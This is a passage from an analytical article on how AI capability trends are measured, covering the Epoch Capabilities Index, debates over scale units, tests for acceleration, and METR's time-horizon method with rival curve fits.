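| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Steady |
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 | Slowing |
| Gumbel (an asymmetric S) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | Accelerating |

If four successive annual models got those scores, the choice of link alone would determine whether capability was slowing down or speeding up. With many overlapping benchmarks the effect is much smaller, because models in the middle of one benchmark's range are at the edge of another's. Data that cover the whole curve can favour one link over another, but the differences between links are hard to see in a few dozen noisy scores.

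### Lewis's argument that no scale is the right one

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis extended this worry to every measure of AI capability. Calling growth exponential, or saying that it is slowing, requires a scale on which each additional unit is the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, and converting to Fahrenheit does not change that. Claims of doubling also require a true zero. According to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, differences and ratios between ability scores are meaningful only if they correspond to real relations between the models.

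Lewis argues that AI measures fail at one of two steps. A test result has to reflect the trait it tests, and that trait has to correspond to what people care about. If either connection is loose, scores still preserve order but not the size of differences. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but not necessarily 50% better.

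Some measures have real units, but equal steps in those units may not be equal gains in ability. Elo ratings, used in chess, measure the odds of winning. An engine that never loses to people is not infinitely better at chess, though, and most useful work has no opponent. Training loss is also a real quantity, but so is human reaction time, and few people would call someone who reacts twice as fast twice as clever. Time horizons are measured in minutes, but treating minutes as units of ability makes a single recent version upgrade count for more than all earlier progress combined.

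Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the article, gives Anthropic's figures for loss and for its own version of the ECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 against o3's 149, so loss and the index rank these two models differently.

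Lewis's most serious objection to the ECI is that its benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. Benchmark makers want tests that separate current and near-future models, and Epoch, with good reason, prefers unsaturated benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that deliberately covers fields where frontier models should matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. If AI progress were slowing while new benchmarks separated models ever more finely, the two effects could cancel and leave the ECI trend straight.

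The slopes in the item response model are meant to remove this effect, but they do so only if every benchmark has the same S-shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

The ECI also assumes that one number can summarise a model's capability. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Adding software benchmarks to the index could therefore put Fable 5.1, the older model, back in front. If new benchmarks increasingly test what new models do best, those models' scores will rise faster than they would on a fixed set of tests.

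### Replies and concessions

When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, which is an exponential relationship. Epoch does not claim that everything is linear in ECI points.

A forecaster can also avoid the question of units by using the fitted curve that Epoch publishes for each benchmark to convert ECI values into expected scores. Someone who expects the index to reach a certain value next year can predict scores on named tests and later check them. The choice of units doesn't affect these predictions, because any stretching of the scale would stretch the conversion curves too. This works only for benchmarks with enough results to fit a curve, and it can't predict performance on work that no benchmark covers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own staff. None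 of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Lewis also concedes that the choice of link function matters relatively little for the broad sweep of the ECI, since the scores correlate at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. He allows that people can roughly order the distances between levels as well as the levels themselves, and that thermometers once had similar faults, which physicists removed by improving theory and instruments together. He grants that a system that can do tasks twice as long could plausibly count as twice as productive, but he thinks this helps only a little, because time horizons translate only loosely into economic usefulness. He considers economic indicators the least bad measure for questions about AI in general, and he advises breaking other questions down into specific ones where possible.

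His argument is stronger against claims about the shape of a curve, such as "capability grows exponentially", than against claims about timing. Whatever the units, a sharp change of slope at a particular date needs an explanation, either in the models or in the tests.

### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
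- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas, t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
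| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new rate or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | A new rate after the break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Constant percentage growth |
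| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The time horizons had already been converted to logarithms, so an exponential fitted to them means that the horizons' growth rate rises exponentially.

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, an out-of-sample test repeated with the cut-off date moved forward one observation at a time. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors within six months of the cut-off. To test whether the ranking was stable, it dropped single observations or blocks of a tenth of the data and checked whether another curve ranked first.

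Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single line from 2023. For the fourth, WeirdML V2, the single line did best. Across the other three, the reasoning split predicted best, with a one-off jump and a rate two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The conclusions held when Epoch changed which models it counted and how it treated the gaps between releases.

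Acceleration in three of the four measures is weaker evidence than it sounds. The measures rate many of the same models, and some of the mathematics benchmarks are also used to calculate the ECI. Depending on the measure, there are only two to four separate six-month windows between the first cut-off and the study's publication. Epoch describes its stability check as approximate, not as a formal statistical test. It also notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

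WeirdML V2 is the exception, and progress there did not speed up. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

Lewis offers a different explanation for the break. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, or about twice as sharply without the statistical penalty that pulls the slopes together. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once these became the main benchmarks in use, while WeirdML V2, a single test with a gentler slope, would show no break. He calls this explanation far from conclusive.

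The penalty cannot explain the whole effect. If new benchmarks were twice as sharp and the fitted model treated them as 1.5 times as sharp, it would overstate recent gains by about a third, but Epoch found a rate two to three times as fast. The rest would have to come from the tests favouring what reasoning models do best. Giving old and new models the same test, with questions from very easy to very hard, could separate the explanations.

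### What a change of scale leaves intact

Suppose z = f(y) is another capability scale, where f is smooth and increasing. By the chain rule, the rate of progress on the new scale is f′(y) times the rate on the old one. If two lines meet at a break, y is the same on both sides, so f′(y) cancels and the ratio of the slopes just before and after the break is the same on every such scale. A sudden jump also remains a jump. But a smooth bend can disappear, because some choice of f will straighten any steadily rising curve.

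The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a jump at its break as well as a change of slope, so the acceleration is only partly protected from a change of scale. In September 2024 the trend for reasoning models started at 137.3, while Epoch AI put the trend for other models at about 132.6. The slope was 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for other models, a ratio of 2.2. On a scale that doubles every five points, roughly the scale of time horizons, the ratio becomes 4.3. On a scale where each five points count for half as much as the previous five, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the jump accounts for nearly all the remaining acceleration.

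Rescaling the index by a smooth function f preserves the order of the models and the sudden advance of reasoning models over their contemporaries. It preserves the size of the speed-up only approximately, and it does not preserve the straightness of the line since 2024. If new benchmarks put a bend in the scale in 2024, as Lewis suspects, f is not smooth and the break could come from the scale.

### A broken line, a bend or a single line?

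Epoch AI published its latest trend in September 2026, using 13 reasoning models and 10 others, each of which led its group when it came out. Fitting the three shapes to Epoch's scores by ordinary least squares allows a direct comparison. The fits use the 18 models that set an overall record on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Curve | Fitted constants | Typical miss |
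|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 3.2 points |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2.4 points |
| Two lines, split at September 2024 | 4 | 1.2 points |

The broken line fits better than a single straight line, by far more than its extra constants can explain. But the break was chosen after seeing the data, and the slope before it is uncertain. GPT-4's score of 126 has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been anywhere from zero to about seven points a year.

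Within the reasoning era, all 13 scores up to June lie within about two points of a straight line. A quadratic cuts the squared error by 10%, less than the 14% needed for the Akaike criterion to favor it for 13 scores. The data are still compatible with a mild acceleration, since the slope of the quadratic rises by 2.6 points a year each year, with a standard error of 2.5.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, 2026, up from a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The September trend had predicted 168, with a 90% prediction interval that ended at about 174. Adding Fable 5.2 alone to the 13 earlier models changes the conclusion, because the quadratic now has 53% less squared error than the straight line. For July 2027, the straight line now predicts 180 and the quadratic 189.

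Bogaart and her colleagues rightly caution that this model is just one data point. They suggest that AI may be speeding up progress by contributing to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that possibility from inside the company. But Epoch had just changed its scoring method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average, and its published figures for Astra went from 166 to 169.

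Anthropic's version of the index also suggests that scores at the top of the scale are imprecise. For several models from 2024 and early 2025, it agrees with Epoch's to within about two points. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that it gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4. That is more than five points above Epoch's figure, a gap equal to over four months of progress at the September rate. Lifland also notes that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the same index, so Fable 5.2 may not be a fluke. Until more models arrive, the broken line with a steady slope since 2024 is the best description of the data through June. A further acceleration since then is plausible, but the evidence for it rests on very few points.

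## How the time-horizon measure produces its trend

METR avoids the arbitrary units of a capability index by expressing an AI model's ability in minutes of human work. It times people on a set of tasks, fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on the same tasks, and then fits a line to the results plotted against release dates. METR's choices affect the outcome at every step, and some critics think those choices make an exponential trend almost inevitable.

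### From timed tasks to a trend line

Since January 2026, METR has used 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. According to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI models and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

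The people METR hires start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. When AI models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, so the horizon also does not describe how long a model works.

METR runs each model on each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

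p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β). With β = 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes.

Doubling the time horizon h multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^β, which is 1.6 if β = 0.7. If the old model completed a task 50% of the time, the new model completes it 62% of the time, a smaller change than "twice the horizon" suggests.

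A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may solve some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs gave the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Repeating runs on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of tasks.

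Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that led the field when they came out, and fits a least-squares line. The slope is the number of doublings per year.

### Is the exponential built in?

The blogger shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) that the straight line follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. shash42 recovered the same kind of line from only each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed β of 0.7, without using the results on individual tasks.

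A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the trend is exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' overall scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. Suppose 100 tasks run from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes, with ten tasks in each of the ten doublings. A model that solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it gains 10 points each time its horizon doubles.

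| Year | Score with steady gains | Horizon | Score with shrinking gains | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 minutes | 20% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 40% | 16 minutes | 40% | 16 minutes |
| 2 | 60% | 64 minutes | 50% | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 80% | 256 minutes | 55% | 45 minutes |

With steady gains, the horizon doubles every six months. METR's real tasks span nearly 17 doublings, from one second to 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly across that range, each doubling would correspond to about 6 points, which matches Lewis's estimate.

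The critics are therefore right that the method turns steady gains in score into exponential gains in minutes. But the method did not guarantee steady gains. Applying the same calculation to the shrinking gains in the table gives a doubling time that lengthens from six months to a year and then to two years.

The raw score is no more basic than the horizon, because it depends on how many tasks of each length the test includes. If METR doubled the number of tasks longer than 32 minutes in the example above, a model with a 32-minute horizon would score 33% instead of 50%. Its horizon would still be 32 minutes, because the curve gives the chance of success at each task length.

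The trend depends little on the choice of a logistic curve. The METR employee fitted a straight line to each model's success rates instead and still got exponential growth, with much wider error bars. Another commenter assumed no formula, estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, and kept every length where the estimate was statistically compatible with 50%. This widened the intervals somewhat but gave a similar overall trend.

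### Whether length measures difficulty

The horizon depends more heavily on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of the time it takes people. A METR researcher offered an intuitive reason in the same discussion, which is that a task at one level of complexity consists of several tasks from the level below, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time. Shopping for groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, buying the food and driving home.

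Data from METR's original tasks support the assumption, though less firmly for long tasks. The average success rate fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of task length, and length explained 83% of the variation in success between tasks. When a commenter removed the very short tasks, the slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 51%. The METR researcher pointed out that a narrower range of lengths lowers this share. Even so, among the tasks that are hard for current models, about half of the variation in success is not explained by length.

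Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI results and fitting a flexible curve between difficulty and human time. The curve was close to a straight line in the logarithm of time, except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Their statistical models predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. Horizon estimates changed most for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

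Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the ability scores their statistical model gave each AI, which are not measured in minutes. After a simple rescaling, the two series were almost identical (r² = 0.996). The ability scores matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's plot is therefore nearly a plot of ability scores with the axis labeled in minutes. Its straight line means that the odds of success on a given task have grown by a roughly constant percentage each year. Lewis's question about every such measure, whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability, applies here too.

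For tasks unlike METR's, the time people need may hardly predict how difficult a task is for a machine. For example, people take longer to multiply longer numbers, but a pocket calculator succeeds every time until the answer no longer fits its display. METR found a weak relation between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them. OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs, a plausible stand-in for the hours they take, did not predict whether its models could do them.

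Even where the method works, time horizons differ greatly between fields. Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the measure, wrote in a note for METR that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### New tasks, new doubling times

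METR's January 2026 expansion of its task set showed how much the choice of tasks matters. METR reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It then retested 14 of its 33 models.

| Models released | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
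| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, but METR had not tested any model from before 2023 on the new tasks. It reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so part of the comparison is between the old data and itself.

The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The line became steeper because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Over two years, the horizon grows about 21-fold at the old rate and about 48-fold at the new one.

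The confidence intervals for the two doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap. But METR calculated them to show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two task sets have more than 150 tasks in common. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

In both task sets, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates. That suggests acceleration, although curves of several shapes fit the same points.

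### How far the hours can move

Time horizons are least certain for the most capable models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry examined the effects of METR's statistical choices, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. That model had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate.

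In one experiment, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had raised the original estimate. The logistic curve gives failure on a trivial task a probability near zero, so a few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently. The gentler curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

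Barry tried about ten other success curves. Of these, a logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It gives a horizon of about eight hours for Opus 4.6.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Of the 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more, only five had measured human times. Some tasks rank among the longest because METR overestimated their length, so the tasks rated longest are probably shorter on average than their ratings.

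| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Barry |
| Other success curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Barry |
| Using only unpublished tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others | Barry |
| Capping task length at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Barry |
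| Correcting for noise in human times | Down about 30% at the frontier, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is plausible | Barry |
| Counting failed human attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

Opus 4.6's time horizon drops when the published tasks are removed, almost entirely because of a few long machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and Barry saw the drop as an example of how much a few problems can affect the result.

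When Barry combined unpublished tasks with the correction for noise, four curves all gave horizons between five and six hours, less than half the published figure. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size amounts to only about five months of progress.

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates of task length because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone fails after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, so including the failures would increase the estimates.

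### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the horizons a lot but barely changed their doubling times. This is because if every human time is twice too long, every horizon doubles too, and the line on the semi-log plot moves up without changing its slope.

Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. If METR's times are right for short tasks but double the true value for the longest ones, correcting them removes one doubling from the measured growth. There were about 12.6 doublings between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 196 days per doubling, so losing one lengthens the doubling time by 9%. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes to 320, or about 6.5 doublings, so losing one lengthens the doubling time by 18%. Errors in the long tasks therefore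 cast more doubt on claims of recent acceleration than on the long-run trend.

The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If METR did, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take ordinary professionals, so the true horizons of recent models would be longer and the true doubling time shorter.

Developers' choice of training tasks can also affect the trend. Shash42 counted only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. Many of the published tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four, and the fitted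 curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Kwa argues more broadly that companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task a computer can mark. Results on such tasks therefore tend to overstate how well models do on other work, and fitting a different curve cannot correct for that.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues addressed this in November with a harder set. They found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. Some of the difference from those estimates may come from METR having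 changed the tasks again.

The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work.

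Models are also improving on these hard-to-score tasks, so the results do not show that judgment is beyond them. But a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not imply a 27-hour horizon on research in general. The time a researcher needs to design an evaluation, for example, is weak evidence of whether a model can design one.

### Horizons from inside AI companies

Records of real work give much shorter time horizons than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of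 about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR later measured a maximum 50% horizon of about 27 hours. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. If the same ratio held, a 27-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours, which is still 13 to 18 times the companies' figures. But 80% horizons are also uncertain. Kwa notes that because METR's curve has only two parameters, better results on long tasks can lower the 80% figure. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

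Naam discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible, which could explain some of the rest. Suppose that 15% of real requests at every length are impossible because the instructions are wrong or the data do not exist. A model can then reach 80% overall only by succeeding on 94% of the others, odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With the slope that METR fitted for Opus 4.6, this would shorten the 80% horizon by another factor of ten, but the 50% horizon by less than half. An 80% horizon from real work may therefore depend as much on the requests as on the model.

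Impossible tasks don't explain Naam's finding on growth as easily. A constant share of them would shorten the internal horizon but not slow its growth, yet Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. Staff may have given better models harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of the improvement, and four months is a short period. But if the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how quickly AI takes over longer pieces of real work.

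### What belongs to the models and what to the measure

The best evidence that the rapid growth is a real property of the models is that it appears under quite different methods. *weirdml time horizons* uses language models' estimates of how long humans would take on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, rather than measured times. Its doubling time since GPT-4 is 4.8 months, close to the 4.3 months that METR found since 2023. But the horizon lengths differ greatly. Opus 4.6 gets a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate.

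A critic quoted in Transformer doubts that agreement between benchmarks means much, because many of them rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This criticism is a good reason not to extend the trend to work in general, but it is a weaker objection to the trend on checkable technical tasks, since training for such tasks is one way models get better at them.

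The trend has also passed a rough test on new data. In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is close to her forecast and less than one doubling above the long-run trend, although it comes from different tasks.

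The exact number of hours mostly reflects the measure, since reasonable measurement choices can halve or double it. Differences of about 20% between doubling times also mostly reflect the measure, since changing the tasks can produce them without any change in the models. The even spacing of the doublings depends on both the models and the measure. Models have improved steadily on a scale of odds, and over METR's range, human time happens to track that scale well enough that it can be labeled in minutes.

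Nguyen and Fithian warn that this may not continue beyond 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are hardly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, as 30-minute tasks were hardly harder than 3-minute ones, the horizon could jump without any unusual progress. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall even as models keep improving at the same pace. It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

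## Exponential, accelerating or levelling off: rival fits to time horizons

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its time horizons, which assumes exponential growth. Other analysts have fitted nearly the same data with logistic curves, which level off, and hyperbolas, which reach infinity at a finite date. Their conclusions conflict because the curves are similar over the range METR has measured but diverge enormously beyond it.

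### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

A logistic curve starts out as an exponential and gradually falls behind it. If L is the ceiling and u stands for e^(r(t−m)), the logistic formula becomes y = L·u/(1 + u). Early on, u is tiny, so y is almost exactly L·u, which is the exponential that the curve follows at first. Dividing y by L·u leaves 1/(1 + u), so the curve falls short of its exponential by

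1 − 1/(1 + u) = u/(1 + u) = y/L.

The shortfall equals y/L, the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached. The growth rate is below r by the same fraction, because differentiating ln y gives r·(1 − y/L).

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the early exponential | Doubling time compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6% | 1.07 times as long |
| 1/4 | 25% | 1.33 times as long |
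| 1/2 | 50% | 2 times as long |
| 4/5 | 80% | 5 times as long |

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put the error bars on a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. If horizons follow a logistic curve, a model at half the ceiling is a factor of two below the exponential, so the gap would only just reach the edge of the model's error bar. Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalised steep success curves. Barry (METR, 2026) reported that removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is as large as the logistic's shortfall from the exponential at a fifth of its ceiling.

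An analyst has to estimate the early exponential from the same points that might show it levelling off, so the fitted line absorbs part of the bend. Suppose seven models, released one early doubling time apart, follow a logistic curve exactly, and the seventh is at half the ceiling. The best straight line through them on a semi-log plot is within 17% of every model. Its doubling time is 18% longer than the early one, which looks unremarkable. By the ninth model, the line is at 2.4 times the curve's value.

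### METR's own comparison

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons, in minutes, of 11 frontier models. The exponential had an r² of at least 0.96, and the other two fitted poorly.

GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By a rough calculation, an exponential through the GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet points gives five minutes for GPT-4's release date, while a straight line gives 40 minutes and a simple hyperbola gives six seconds. The hyperbola would also reach infinity about a day after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

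METR's researchers did not estimate a ceiling. They expected curves with more parameters to overfit data from so few models, and wrote that, without any sign of levelling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR later called the logistic a poor fit on its website. That is too strong, because a logistic with a distant ceiling can match an exponential as closely as one likes. The website also makes a better argument, that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

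The best evidence for a single exponential was a test on older models. METR first fitted a trend to models released from 2023 onwards, using only tasks that took a minute or more, and got a doubling time of 191 days. It then wrote 66 tasks lasting seconds to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time for the whole period was 212 days, so the trend fitted to the later models had roughly predicted the earlier ones.

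The line that METR now fits to models since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, would fail the same test. Extending it back from GPT-4's horizon of four minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of a tenth of a second instead of two seconds, whereas a doubling time of 191 days gives about one second. The post *METR Time Horizons* therefore splits the trend in two, with growth of about threefold a year before 2024 (a doubling time of 7.6 months) and tenfold since (3.6 months). Epoch AI's study of acceleration also favoured a break when reasoning models arrived.

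*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the slower rate will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. A company can expand one part of its budget much faster than the whole only while that part is small. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

### A ceiling in the summer of 2025

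In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons, in minutes, of 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025. They said METR's paper had put the inflection point far in the future, but the appendix they cite gives no such date, only an argument that a plateau is impossible to predict.

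They also proposed a reason for the slowdown, using a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t)).

Here b is the quality of the base model, r is the contribution of training in step-by-step reasoning (for reasoning models only), and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. When both b and r are logistic, the inflection point for base models falls on November 21, 2024, and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026. If this is right, METR's straight line consists of two successive S-curves, and growth will continue only if developers find something else as productive as reasoning.

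A theorem in the same paper shows how such a sequence can look exponential. It models capability as the product of k logistic curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. Each technology that matures then lowers the growth rate by about one. After the last inflection point, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. With three technologies, the doubling time rises to 1.5 times its original length after the first matures and three times its original length after the second, and growth stops after the third.

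The theorem's simplified model does not match METR's data, though. The logarithm of a logistic curve bends downwards everywhere, and so does any sum of such logarithms. Growth in a product of logistic curves can therefore only slow down on a semi-log plot, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened. The two-component model avoids this problem because the "1 +" in its formula means that reasoning has no effect until it arrives, when it can speed growth up.

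Ge and colleagues scored five curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The square root of that figure gives the typical miss.

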